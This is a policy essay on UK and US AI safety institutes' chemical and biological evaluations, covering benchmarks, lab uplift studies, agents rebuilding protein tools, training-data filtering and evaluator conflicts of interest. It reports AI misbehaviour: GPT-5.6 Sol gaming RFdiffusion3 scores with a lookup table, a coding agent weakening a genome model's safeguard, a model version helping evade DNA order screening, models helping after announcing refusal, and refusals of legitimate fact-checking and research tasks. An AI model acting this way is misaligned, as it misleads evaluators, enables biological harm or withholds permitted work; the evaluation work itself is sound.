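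AISI's published scores stop at models from October 2025, and models have improved since then. SecureBio, the non-profit that worked with AISI on ReproBAIT, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its limited release in June 2026, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model scored higher on three of SecureBio's benchmarks than any model it had previously tested. Anyone relying on AISI's scores is therefore probably underestimating what current models can do on the same kinds of test.

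### Do the scores say much about real-world risk?

Many people who work on biosecurity doubt that results like these can be used to estimate danger. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, made the gap between test results and real danger the main theme of a review drawing on hundreds of papers. His post about the review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026), also gives a small practical example of that gap. He tried to use AI agents to check the review's facts, and nearly every model eventually refused because of the subject. Evaluators often test models with some safeguards removed, so the ability they measure may not be available to an ordinary user, even one with a good reason for asking.

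The research group Epoch AI reached a similar view after examining the biological risk tests of eight AI developers. It found that public benchmarks saturate quickly, meaning that models score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them. Even benchmarks designed around practical laboratory skills had saturated. Such tests almost always leave out much of what makes real work difficult, so Epoch AI was unsure what the high scores imply about weapons.

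*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) appeared three days before the Trends Report. It describes a study of ten employees at Los Alamos National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy's network, who had never worked in a wet lab. Five had o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Over three days they had to insert a supplied plasmid into bacteria, get the bacteria to produce proinsulin (the substance from which the body makes insulin) and prepare a sample for analysis.

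Three of the five people with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. Participants had the most trouble on the second day, when they had to grow the bacteria to the right density before starting production. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The total for the group without AI is unclear, because Romero-Severson and colleagues describe one additional success, which would make two, but give the total as three.

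The researchers say the pilot was too small to give a statistically significant answer, and its first-attempt result is consistent both with uplift and with none. Three of the five participants with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five without it. That gives an odds ratio of 6 (3/2 divided by 1/4), which is higher than AISI's 4.7. But if AI made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, a gap at least this large in one direction or the other would turn up about half the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what people could do alone.

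The researchers' observations may be more useful than their counts. In early trials, a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and sound repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. Volunteers found that version distracting and generally went back to text. Using o1 seemed to solve the button problem, but participants complained that its answers were so long that reading them slowed the experiment down. A test that scores single answers would not show any of this. The button errors are also a reason for caution about AISI's results with photographs, since a model can interpret a picture of a dish correctly and still misdescribe the machine beside it.

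Larger studies are also inconclusive. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, discuss a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on parts of a virology procedure. Those with access to language models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing the tasks, though they made modestly more progress on the intermediate steps. In another study the same year, novices with a language model were 4.16 times more accurate on eight sets of computer-based tasks than those with only the internet. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI currently helps much more with digital work than with physical work.

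If that is right, it would reconcile most of the published evidence. AISI's strongest result from studies with people is on protocol writing, which is digital work. Its claim about novices in the lab is compatible with the 153-person trial, because AISI says that novices can succeed with a model but doesn't say that they would have failed without one.

There are three reasons not to take too much comfort from the trial. According to an analysis that Chan and colleagues describe, such trials understate the danger because the hands-on knowledge that scientists pick up over years is less of a barrier than people assume. The trial also tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best. Finally, physical skill matters less to somebody with access to automated equipment. In May 2024, AISI found that models made up functions for laboratory robots, but in later experiments that Chan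 and colleagues mention, a script written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high successfully directed a robot to assemble DNA.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of specialised laboratory troubleshooting, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions within their own fields scored 22.1%. This partly answers the objection that a model beats experts only because no expert can cover a whole question set. As Chan and colleagues say, the result doesn't establish that anyone could complete an experiment with the model's help.

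Some of the benchmarks are still informative. RAND, a US research organisation, analysed them with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks no longer distinguish between models. Some difficult tasks still do, and recent gains have been concentrated in those, which are also the tasks that researchers think bear most on real-world risk. That connection to risk is still a theory, but this is not the pattern one would expect if models were improving only on easy or irrelevant questions.

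The institutes have cautioned that question-set scores may not reflect real-world risk. In its first results, UK AISI wrote that it was "acutely aware" of a possible gap between test performance and real use, and that its work gave no assurance that a model was safe or unsafe. In the o1 report, the US team said it remained uncertain how the model's biological capabilities would translate into real-world risks, partly for lack of laboratory uplift data. It thought multiple-choice tests were informative mainly when a model does badly, and that once a model reaches expert level, evaluators need studies of people doing laboratory work.

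AISI has acted on that view by running such studies and by testing protocols in a wet lab. It also warns that its scores could understate what models can do. The Trends Report says there are signs that troubleshooting ability translates into "meaningful real-world assistance". AISI's critics would most like to check this claim, but AISI has published no numbers from the laboratory studies behind it.

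The dispute has also changed since 2024, when models scored below specialists on most practical questions and the US institute could treat the low scores as modest reassurance, even if the tests were flawed. Critics are right that a high score doesn't prove a model is dangerous, but it offers no reassurance either. To argue that current models give novices little help, a government now has to rely on laboratory trials, and the largest trial in Chan and colleagues' review used models that are more than a year old.

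## What have the teams found about specialised biological AI tools?

Public work on specialised tools is newer than work on chatbots, and almost all of it is British. On 26 October 2026, AISI's chem-bio team published two studies. In ReproBAIT, the team and the non-profit SecureBio tested whether coding agents could rebuild existing biological tools from limited descriptions. In the second study, the team and researchers from Oxford and elsewhere tested whether leaving virus data out of a protein model's training is a good enough safeguard for an openly released model.

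### Why test these tools as well as chatbots?

Biological AI tools are mostly used for ordinary research. Around half of the models in the database behind Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* design proteins or small molecules such as drugs, and another 13% are for genetic modification. A smaller group predicts the properties of pathogens, such as drug resistance. These predictions could help a public health laboratory or someone planning harm.

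The output of these tools has become harder to dismiss as theoretical. *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report about two models that designed complete genomes for a bacteriophage, a virus that infects only bacteria. The models produced about 700,000 designs. Researchers made the 285 most promising, and 16 of them worked, some better than the natural virus the models had started from. The researchers had discarded more than 99.9% of the designs, and about one in 18 of the rest worked, so the result still depended on careful selection and a good laboratory.

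These tools are also hard to control. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that developers typically release them with open weights and that they are smaller than frontier language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. Developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas a company can cut off someone who misuses its chatbot. Righetti and colleagues report that more than 100 researchers have endorsed safety tests before release, but that developers have run them for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

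A coding agent can operate a biological tool for its user, and Righetti and his co-authors worry that it could also modify the tool or build a new one. Building one used to take a skilled team. Dozens of academics worked on OpenFold, a retrained version of AlphaFold2, but three graduate students at MIT later matched the accuracy of AlphaFold 3 in four months. Because the work is mostly machine learning engineering, an agent that programs well may be able to do much of it without special training in biology.

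In a trial, one of Righetti's co-authors, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safeguard on an open genome model. The agent never refused. Righetti and colleagues thought the risk from this model was low because better ones were already public, and they sent a draft to AISI and CAISI before publishing. They found that most AI companies test whether a language model gives dangerous biological information or operates biological tools, but don't seem to test systematically whether it can modify or build such tools.

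NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (May 2026) described progress in the specialised tools themselves as steady and incremental, but noted that coding agents were lowering the barriers to computational biology. A team that tests only the specialised tools would therefore miss the effect of coding agents.

### Can an agent rebuild a tool from its paper?

Some developers publish a paper about a biological tool but keep the code, the trained model or the data to themselves, either to sell the tool or to limit misuse. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested how much protection this gives against coding agents. They chose three tools:

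- a commercial tool that designs drug-like molecules, which they don't name and whose code isn't public
- ProteinMPNN, which takes the shape of a protein and proposes a chain of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that should fold into it
- RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures

A panel of language models rated the complexity of each tool from 0 to 100. The molecule tool scored 26, ProteinMPNN 43 and RFdiffusion3 73. The agents had to reproduce only one function of each tool. For RFdiffusion3, this was generating protein backbones on their own, though the full tool can also design them around other molecules.

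For each attempt, an agent got the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the abstract or the full text of the tool's paper. It worked in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with internet access only to an approved list of sources for installing software packages. The researchers kept the test data and the scoring program in a separate environment, so the agent couldn't copy the answers or change its score.

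They compared Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-2.4T. They also tried Claude Fable 5, but it refused the task. Each agent attempted each tool three times with the abstract and three times with the paper, for a total of 72 attempts.

The main measure is reproduction fidelity:

fidelity = score of the agent's tool ÷ score of the released tool

For ProteinMPNN, the score is the share of positions where the tool's amino acid matches the natural protein's. The released version scores 50.9%. Claude's best attempt had a fidelity of 112.5%, which is a score of about 57% (50.9% × 1.125). Random guessing would score about 5%, a fidelity of 10%.

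| Agent | Molecule tool: abstract / paper | ProteinMPNN: abstract / paper | RFdiffusion3: abstract / paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 102% / 101% | 101% / 110% | 20% / 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 101% / 100% | 82% / 91% | 101% / 100%, but not genuine |
| Kimi K3 | 101% / 99% | 87% / 92% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 101% / 100% | 68% / 77% | 2% / 18% |

These are averages of three attempts. The results for the molecule tool are the least informative, even though they look impressive. They measure only the percentage of its outputs that are chemically valid molecules. The original tool scores 97.5%, so no agent could have exceeded a fidelity of about 103%. A valid molecule may also have no useful effect.

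The ProteinMPNN results are better evidence of Claude's skill. When the researchers ran the original training code under the same 12-hour limit, it reached only 89% of the published performance. Claude did better with only the abstract to work from. The researchers don't think Claude built a better tool overall. Claude concentrated on one score, which the original developers had less reason to do.

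No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol got nearly perfect marks by returning known protein structures from a lookup table, and between 86% and 98% of its backbones were almost identical to existing ones. Judged by its scores alone, it would have appeared to solve the hardest task. Claude's two best attempts scored 58% and 60%, but nearly all of their backbones were made of spirals and lacked the flat sheets found in 98 of 100 backbones from the released tool. It may be easier to get high scores with such simple shapes.

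Even so, the agents' failure on RFdiffusion3 is weak reassurance. The tool's own training code scored zero in 12 hours on the same hardware, so the agents may have lacked time more than ability. An attempt cost between $13 and $31 on average, depending on the tool, and all 72 together cost about $1,500, so someone with a real motive could afford a much longer run.

### Did the agents remember the answers?

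ProteinMPNN has been public since 2022 and RFdiffusion3 since September 2025, so the agents may have learned from the original papers and code during training. If they did, agents working without the paper would still have had the information in it.

The researchers checked for recall in two ways. First, they had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, search the record of each attempt for details that the agent couldn't have got from the material provided. It found clear signs of recall in 7 of the 72 attempts and possible signs in 17 more. It flagged 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, compared with 4 for RFdiffusion3 and 3 for the molecule tool. Second, the researchers measured how much of the agents' code exactly matched the original in stretches of at least 25 tokens, the small units into which software divides text. The average match was highest, at 6.3%, when Claude rebuilt ProteinMPNN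 from the abstract.

Claude's 101% from the abstract alone may therefore partly reflect memory. GPT-5.6 Sol's result is more convincing because its three ProteinMPNN attempts from the abstract averaged 82% with no flags and no measurable overlap with the original code. This doesn't rule out memory, since an agent can know a method without copying its code, but it suggests that the agents weren't simply reproducing memorised code.

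Giving the agents the full paper raised the average fidelity for ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no consistent difference for the other tools. In the abstract on AISI's website, Muthupandiyan and colleagues wrote that recreating a tool could "invalidate" controls on who may use it, but in the paper itself they used "weaken". "Weaken" fits the evidence better, because the agents clearly rebuilt only one function each of two tools, using training data the researchers supplied. If a tool's developer keeps the data secret, an agent would first have to find or create a substitute.

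### Does leaving out dangerous data help?

Developers who release a tool's weights can't control who uses it, so some try to make the tool less dangerous by removing certain data before training. The developers of the genome model Evo 2, for example, left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, out of its training data. According to AISI, some developers have cited such filtering to justify releasing weights openly.

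In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of filtering training data. A protein language model learns by predicting amino acids hidden in a sequence. The researchers trained these models from scratch in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers). At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on filtered versions. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, and the broadest removed all viral proteins and their close relatives. Any difference between filtered and unfiltered models of the same size should come from the missing data.

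They then tested how well the models predicted hidden amino acids, the effects of mutations, and which distant parts of a protein touch each other. For mutations, they compared each model's ranking with laboratory measurements, where a correlation of 1 means the order is the same. For viral proteins, the correlation was 0.196 higher in the largest unfiltered model than in the smallest. With all viral proteins filtered out, the same increase in size raised it by 0.071, or 36% as much. For other proteins, the two gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231).

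Filtering made the models worse at virus tasks without harming their other work, and the effect was greater in larger models. But in the largest model, the researchers could be confident of worse mutation predictions for only one family of viruses, and that family also accounted for most of the loss in predicting hidden amino acids. A developer who reported only the average would mislead readers about how well the filter worked on other viruses.

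In the second-largest models, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but increased the loss in predicting viral sequences by a factor of only 1.6. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit of filtering from a narrow filter that removes about 0.1% of the data.

In its summary, AISI calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". People who have a model's weights can train it further, which can restore what filtering removed. This was harder with larger models, but the researchers concluded that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself.

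An earlier result on text models was more encouraging. In the University of Oxford's (2025) announcement of a filtering study it did with AISI and the research group EleutherAI, Stephen Casper of AISI said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training attempts. Maiwald and colleagues accept that filtering lasts longer than safeguards added after training, but they don't consider it very durable in text models either.

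Their own study has limits too. They trained each model only once, for fewer steps than the developers of the original ESM-2 models, and tested a single design. Longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. They also measured how well the models predict, and there is no benchmark yet for converting this into a risk of harm. They withheld the models, the filtered data and the code for further training.

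### What has the US team published?

CAISI's Chem/Bio team evaluates biomolecular prediction and design, according to NIST. The centre doesn't appear to have published any results on biological AI tools, even though they were the main subject of its 2024 request for public comments.

The closest published work comes from NIST, the AI centre's parent agency. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used harmless proteins to test whether AI could redesign a protein so that it still worked but screening software no longer recognised it. They found that the AI systems of the time couldn't do this reliably, and that testing such designs takes a lot of time, skill and money. This may help explain why a centre with such a small budget has published nothing similar. It is unclear whether the AI centre took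 part in the study.

Other American researchers are studying how agents use these tools. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, by Lee, Worland and colleagues, is an initial assessment for RAND. Steph Guerra, a co-author, is presumably the Stephanie Guerra who was the contact for the 2024 request.

### Should developers restrict access?

Under managed access, a developer lets only approved people use a tool, usually after checking who they are and what they want it for. Righetti and colleagues want this for the most powerful tools with dangerous uses, because filtering is too easy to undo once the weights are public. AISI's filtering study supports that claim. If a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can't retrain the model, and the developer can give a vaccine laboratory access to the full version instead of releasing a weakened one to everybody.

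ReproBAIT complicates the argument for managed access, since people who are refused a tool may be able to build a substitute. Managed access can still be useful if it stops only some of them. It makes most sense for the most complex tools, and the agents failed on the most complex one. Restricting a tool as simple as ProteinMPNN would achieve little, even if its weights weren't already public.

The case for openness rests on the tools' value to research. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, mentions a biological model that produced a new hypothesis about cancer cells and a possible route to treatment. Scientists who have the weights can check such claims and adapt a tool to their own problem. An approval process delays them, and a student or a small laboratory in a poorer country may find it harder to qualify than a large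 drug company.

Supporters of openness can also point to the limited evidence of danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on language models and biological tools and judged it to be early and often speculative. The experiments have since improved, but neither of AISI's studies measures harm. Restrictions definitely hinder research, while their benefit depends on how likely an attack is and whether the tool would make a difference to it.

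Better coding agents will add less risk than ReproBAIT suggests if dangerous abilities also require data that takes decades of laboratory work to produce, because an agent can write a program in an afternoon but can't do that work. Righetti and his co-authors estimate, for example, that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The public archive of protein structures it was trained on took decades and about $12 billion to build. The researchers think data may be a strong bottleneck but aren't sure, since some narrow tasks may need very little of it.

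AISI's filtering study gives some support to controls on data. When the researchers removed only some viruses from the data, the models mostly got worse at those viruses and didn't make up the loss by learning from the remaining ones. Righetti's group and Maiwald's both discuss a proposal to require people to prove their identity and get approval before using the most worrying new datasets. The proposal would do little about existing data, most of which is already public.

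Righetti and his co-authors also want mandatory screening of DNA orders, which works wherever a design came from. NTI reported in May that Congress had its first serious bipartisan bill to require such screening. Screening leaves researchers free to use open tools, but it has to keep up with them. The NIST finding that AI couldn't reliably disguise a protein dates from 2025.

Present evidence best supports restricting new hazardous data and a few of the most capable models, while leaving ordinary tools and their methods open. Keeping methods secret seems to offer too little protection to justify preventing other scientists from checking and improving the work. In ReproBAIT, agents without the full paper scored only about eight percentage points lower on ProteinMPNN and showed no consistent drop elsewhere. However, the agents may have remembered parts of the ProteinMPNN paper, so secrecy could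 still protect a tool that no model has seen before.

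## Which work goes to outside contractors?

AISI ran its test of coding agents with SecureBio, which also has a contract with the US centre and tests unreleased models for OpenAI. Overlaps like this are common because few people can do all the jobs an evaluation involves.

The work starts with threat analysis, which means deciding what an attacker would need help with. Specialists then write questions and marking schemes, and other specialists answer the questions to set the expert baseline. A wet lab may check whether high-scoring answers work in practice. Finally, someone runs the test on a model and interprets the score.

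Job descriptions, procurement notices and the 2024 National Security Memorandum show who does most of this:

| Job | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis | AISI staff, with advice from across government; Dstl's share isn't public | The US centre and other agencies; the memorandum had Homeland Security supply threat information |
| Questions and marking schemes | AISI staff and outside suppliers | The centre's staff; Scale AI for DualChem; five firms available to order from |
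| Expert baselines | Outside suppliers | Unclear; the five firms could provide them |
| Laboratory validation | AISI arranges it and expects to use some outside laboratories | Unclear; Signature Science offers laboratory studies |
| Running the test | AISI staff | The centre's staff; the memorandum had the Department of Energy provide facilities for classified tests |
| Interpreting the result | AISI staff | The centre's staff; the memorandum had Homeland Security help with classified tests |

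Both governments mostly keep the last two jobs for their own staff. AISI runs its tests on Inspect, software that it wrote and released for anyone to use in May 2024. Outsiders are most useful for jobs that need many specialists for a short time. A question set may need a protein chemist for a fortnight, but a team of about 20 has little reason to employ one for years.

Clearance requirements probably send some American work to outside contractors too. In a vacancy notice for a senior biologist on CAISI's chem-bio team, NIST required applicants to already hold a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence. AISI, by contrast, sponsors its recruits through vetting. A university virologist without the clearance couldn't take the NIST job but could presumably write unclassified questions for a contractor.

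### What the UK has bought

The UK relied on outsiders from the start because its first researchers came from machine learning. The UK government wrote in September 2023 that leading on AI safety "does not mean starting from scratch or working alone". The Frontier AI Taskforce's first partners included RAND and ARC Evals, a non-profit that assesses catastrophic risks from frontier models.

In October 2023 the taskforce added Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). Gryphon, an American consultancy, was the biosecurity specialist. The new contracts covered how AI can improve human abilities in specialised fields, which is close to what testers now call uplift. By the end of the month the taskforce had 11 partners, including OpenMined. Most of the partners OpenMined lists are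 AI or cybersecurity organisations, though RAND also studies biological risks.

Procurement notices show what the institute bought once it had its own chem-bio staff. DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations* valued one project at £950,000 (about $1.3 million), excluding VAT. The most informative description is in *AISI ChemBio*, a notice from the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero, which shares a purchasing team with DSIT. Suppliers would write questions or tasks and marking schemes, provide expert baselines, supply experts to grade answers, and support studies of human uplift in biology. AISI would give them detailed guidance on each item. According to DSIT, the work included helping to calibrate autograders.

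AISI has described its two main question sets as its own, and it may have written them without help. But under the contract, suppliers were to write at least some of the wider suite. That saves the team's biologists a lot of time, but it also means AISI has to trust people outside government not to leak the questions and answers they know.

The institute bought several related services. DSIT published an award notice for biology benchmarking in July 2024, and that same year it sought biology tests in which a model can use tools. The contract database Stotles lists an award for human uplift studies on biological capabilities. The total cost is hard to work out because a record of AISI's chemistry benchmarking contract also gives a value of £950,000. This is probably the value of the whole project repeated, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

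A larger contract covered tests in all of AISI's subjects. AISI (2025) wanted outside evaluations to "massively increase" the number in its suite, and it paid a company to administer a fund for them from October 2024 to March 2025. According to a record of the award, the company was Smarter Society and the contract was worth £2.3 million. The share spent on chemistry and biology isn't public. The official notice of the contract is dated October 2025, six months after the contract ended, so a lack of recent notices is weak evidence that AISI has stopped buying.

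### Five firms for the US to call on

The US centre started later and planned to spend less. On 2 April 2025 it published a request for firms to help assess the chemical and biological capabilities of frontier models "on an as needed basis". NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* describes this as a new requirement with no existing contractor. Any firm could compete. NIST warned bidders that it might cancel the request because it still lacked approvals under the administration's cost-cutting order.

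The approvals evidently came, and on 14 August NIST chose five firms. NIST's award notice of the same name (2025) lists them:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a large non-profit research organisation in Ohio
- Deloitte Consulting, which had bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024
- Frontier Design Group, a firm in Virginia
- SecureBio
- Signature Science, a scientific consultancy in Texas

Each firm has a basic ordering agreement, which sets terms in advance. According to Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*, an agency uses one when it expects to need something but doesn't yet know how much or at what price. The agreement doesn't oblige the government to buy anything. When NIST wants work done, it issues the firm a task order with a price.

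The $3 million attached to the agreements is therefore a ceiling and may never be spent. NIST gives it as a total, so the five firms probably share it. The agreements run for one year, with four optional one-year extensions. Over all five years, the ceiling averages $600,000 a year, or about 5% of CAISI's 2026 budget. Split equally, that would be $120,000 per firm per year, which wouldn't pay for a large laboratory study.

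Signature Science (2025) announced its agreement on 21 October, two months after NIST's award. The company began consulting on AI safety in 2023. It offers red-teaming by its threat experts, who also check whether a model's science is correct, and uplift studies with novices in a laboratory. CAISI's Chem/Bio team lists no uplift studies among its own duties, so Signature Science could fill an important gap. However, the announcement describes what the company can do and doesn't mention an order for an uplift study.

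SecureBio received an order for $331,800, about 11% of the ceiling, dated 17 October 2025, according to Federal Compass. This is presumably the research contract that SecureBio says it won from CAISI that year, although the public record doesn't list what SecureBio had to deliver. Federal Compass expected the agreement to end in August 2026, but NIST may have used its first option to extend it.

More than six months passed between the request and that order. Most of that delay should not recur, because NIST can now order from any of the five without another open competition, which may matter more to the centre than the ceiling does.

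### Scale AI's research agreement

Scale AI works with the centre on different terms. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that in February 2025 the company signed a research agreement with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. The usual legal name for this kind of agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner both contribute to an agreed research project. US law lets the laboratory provide staff, equipment and expertise, but it can't give the partner money.

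Whether NIST uses a contract or a cooperative agreement affects who chooses the subject. If NIST wanted 100 questions about laboratory glassware, it could pay Signature Science for them. Under a cooperative agreement, it would have to persuade Scale that the subject was worth its time. Cooperative research costs the government less, but the partner needs a reason other than payment to take part. Scale sells data and testing to AI developers and government agencies, so one reason may be that working with NIST helps its reputation.

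Using contractors also affects what the public can see. Scale published DualChem under its own name in October 2026, four months after officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model-testing reports. Neither institute had published a chemistry score since AISI's trends report of December 2025, so the newest public chemistry result came from Scale.

### What DualChem found

DualChem tests models on dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that can be used both for legitimate research and to cause harm. Its 600 questions cover designing molecules, making and purifying them, checking the result and managing information. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level expertise checked each one. CAISSI and other government experts advised on the benchmark's scope and how to sort the questions into types.

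DualChem's questions are deliberately ambiguous. Each could come from a graduate student with a failed experiment or from someone who intends harm, and the reader can't tell which from the text. Many other safety tests use openly harmful requests, which a model can learn to recognise from the wording.

Scale tested more than 30 models. They averaged about 50%, and the best scored about 67%. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% alone and about 48% with a language model.

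Sehwag doesn't say how many people took part, and the reliability of the result depends heavily on that number. Suppose Scale compared two separate groups, and individual scores in each had a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure). With ten people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 13 points, so the true uplift could be between 3 and 29 points. With 50 in each group, the margin would be about 6 points.

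People using AI scored slightly lower than the average model did alone, and far lower than the best model. They may have used an ordinary model or attempted a harder set of questions. They may also have rejected correct answers because they couldn't tell them from wrong ones. If so, a chatbot's own score overstates how much it helps its user. The participants weren't novices, so the figures don't show how much someone with no chemistry background would gain.

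Models also often recognised that a question could be dual-use but gave a substantial answer anyway, and noticing a risk was only weakly connected to refusing. Scale concludes that refusals alone may not be enough protection. That is reasonable, but answering an ambiguous question isn't necessarily a mistake, since a model that refused all 600 would be useless to the graduate student.

Scale also asked models to rate how serious the dual-use risk was in various scenarios, and their ratings agreed only weakly with human experts' ratings. It would help to know how closely the experts agreed with one another, because two chemists can honestly disagree about the same scenario, and a model can't agree closely with both.

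### What a private evaluator does for a developer

Evaluators like SecureBio also work directly for AI companies, and much faster than the American procurement system allows. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for OpenAI's latest flagship model:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio gets access to the model |
| 30 October | SecureBio sends OpenAI preliminary findings |
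| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to the ones it plans to release |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |
| 2 December | SecureBio publishes a summary and its technical report |

The assessment took 18 days. SecureBio could work so quickly because it already had the tests. It used sets of difficult written questions, two tasks for agents and a test of what the model refuses, and its virologists also questioned the model directly. In SecureBio's April assessment of GPT-5.5, three scientists with PhDs spent about 22 hours on such conversations. None of this involves a wet-lab study with volunteers, which would take longer than 18 days.

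SecureBio had several versions of the model with different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards. In another, OpenAI had switched off its classifiers (separate programs that block hazardous requests) but left the model's own trained refusals in place. Comparing the versions shows which safeguard is preventing hazardous answers.

The new model scored about 61% on the 322-question Virology Capabilities Test with its classifiers off. The expert baseline is 21.6%, and GPT-5.5 scored 52% in April. But the new model did worse than earlier ones on two of SecureBio's other question sets, and SecureBio didn't think the model's biological capabilities had taken a distinct step forward.

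These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they measure what a model knows rather than how much help it would give. If a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right, its score is 60%, although it helped with only 36 questions.

The most important finding came from an agent task that measures whether a model will help somebody get round the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. With the classifiers off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every such request, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused them all. The versions with full safeguards had refused every request, so the fault mattered mainly if someone bypassed the classifiers or OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer.

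SecureBio's testing of OpenAI's product is an unusually clear case of an outside test changing a product before its release. OpenAI decided what to fix, though, and SecureBio could not have delayed the launch if OpenAI had left the problems unfixed. AISI's published chem-bio results don't show whether any of its tests led to similar changes.

### One firm, several clients

An institute's tests are less independent if it hires the firms that developers hire. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that in 2025 SecureBio won its CAISI contract, licensed its tests to several leading developers and assessed models for them before release. SecureBio (2026) announced that it has since joined a group that won a European Commission contract. *SecureBio*, a page in an unofficial guide to Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists two other NIST contractors, Signature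 Science and Deloitte, as co-developers of virology tasks that Anthropic used. So at least three of NIST's five firms have also contributed to the safety testing of a developer whose models CAISI evaluates.

The most obvious difficulty is that SecureBio takes money from a company whose work it assesses. OpenAI covered its costs for the GPT-5.5 assessment, and a company that dislikes a report can hire someone else next time. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, also gave SecureBio $17.2 million, more than 50 times the value of the CAISI order. The grant pays for a separate division, with its own leadership and budget, that detects disease outbreaks. The separation helps, but SecureBio as a whole presumably still has an interest in winning another grant.

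SecureBio may also end up checking its own work. Mueller and Donoughe report that it gave developers training data and lists of dangerous topics to leave out of training, and that these fed into the design of several frontier models. They don't name the models, so it isn't clear whether SecureBio later tested any of them. Financial auditing has a similar problem, and US law forbids a firm to both keep a public company's books and audit them.

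Scale has a similar problem. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of the company in June 2025, four months after Scale signed its agreement with the US institute. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but a benchmark that compares companies' models is easier to trust when none of those companies owns a large part of the firm behind it.

Using the same tests as developers carries a less obvious risk, even if everyone is honest. Suppose a developer and a government both use SecureBio's virology questions, and the questions overstate what a model can do in a real laboratory. The two scores would agree because they share the same error, but officials might take the agreement as confirmation. Governments can avoid this only by having some tests that their contractors don't also sell to developers.

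SecureBio has published detailed rules in response to such concerns. Its payment never depends on the result, and each public report discloses whether it was paid. Developers see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable findings. They may not train on its tests. SecureBio also keeps some questions to itself, so that a model that has seen the others should do noticeably worse on the hidden ones. Apollo Research, another private evaluator, sets out its own rules in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and argues there that the field should learn from larger, established industries.

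Rules a firm writes for itself offer only modest protection. SecureBio also follows a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but it belongs to the forum and helped write the standard. NIST's own biologists are under stricter personal rules. The vacancy notice required the person hired to file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting and every year after.

SecureBio's published findings on OpenAI, a paying client, are better evidence. In April, while still waiting to hear about the foundation's grant, it reported that GPT-5.5 sometimes announced a refusal and then gave much of the requested help anyway. After the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, SecureBio reported that the model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refused over 90%, a result that a firm anxious to please OpenAI would probably have left out.

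Outsiders see only the reports that SecureBio decides to publish. It promises its own report where disclosure is "appropriate", so it could withhold one for good reasons, such as keeping hazardous details secret, or for bad ones. An evaluator could also gradually soften its conclusions without anyone asking it to, and a reader of individual reports would find that hard to notice.

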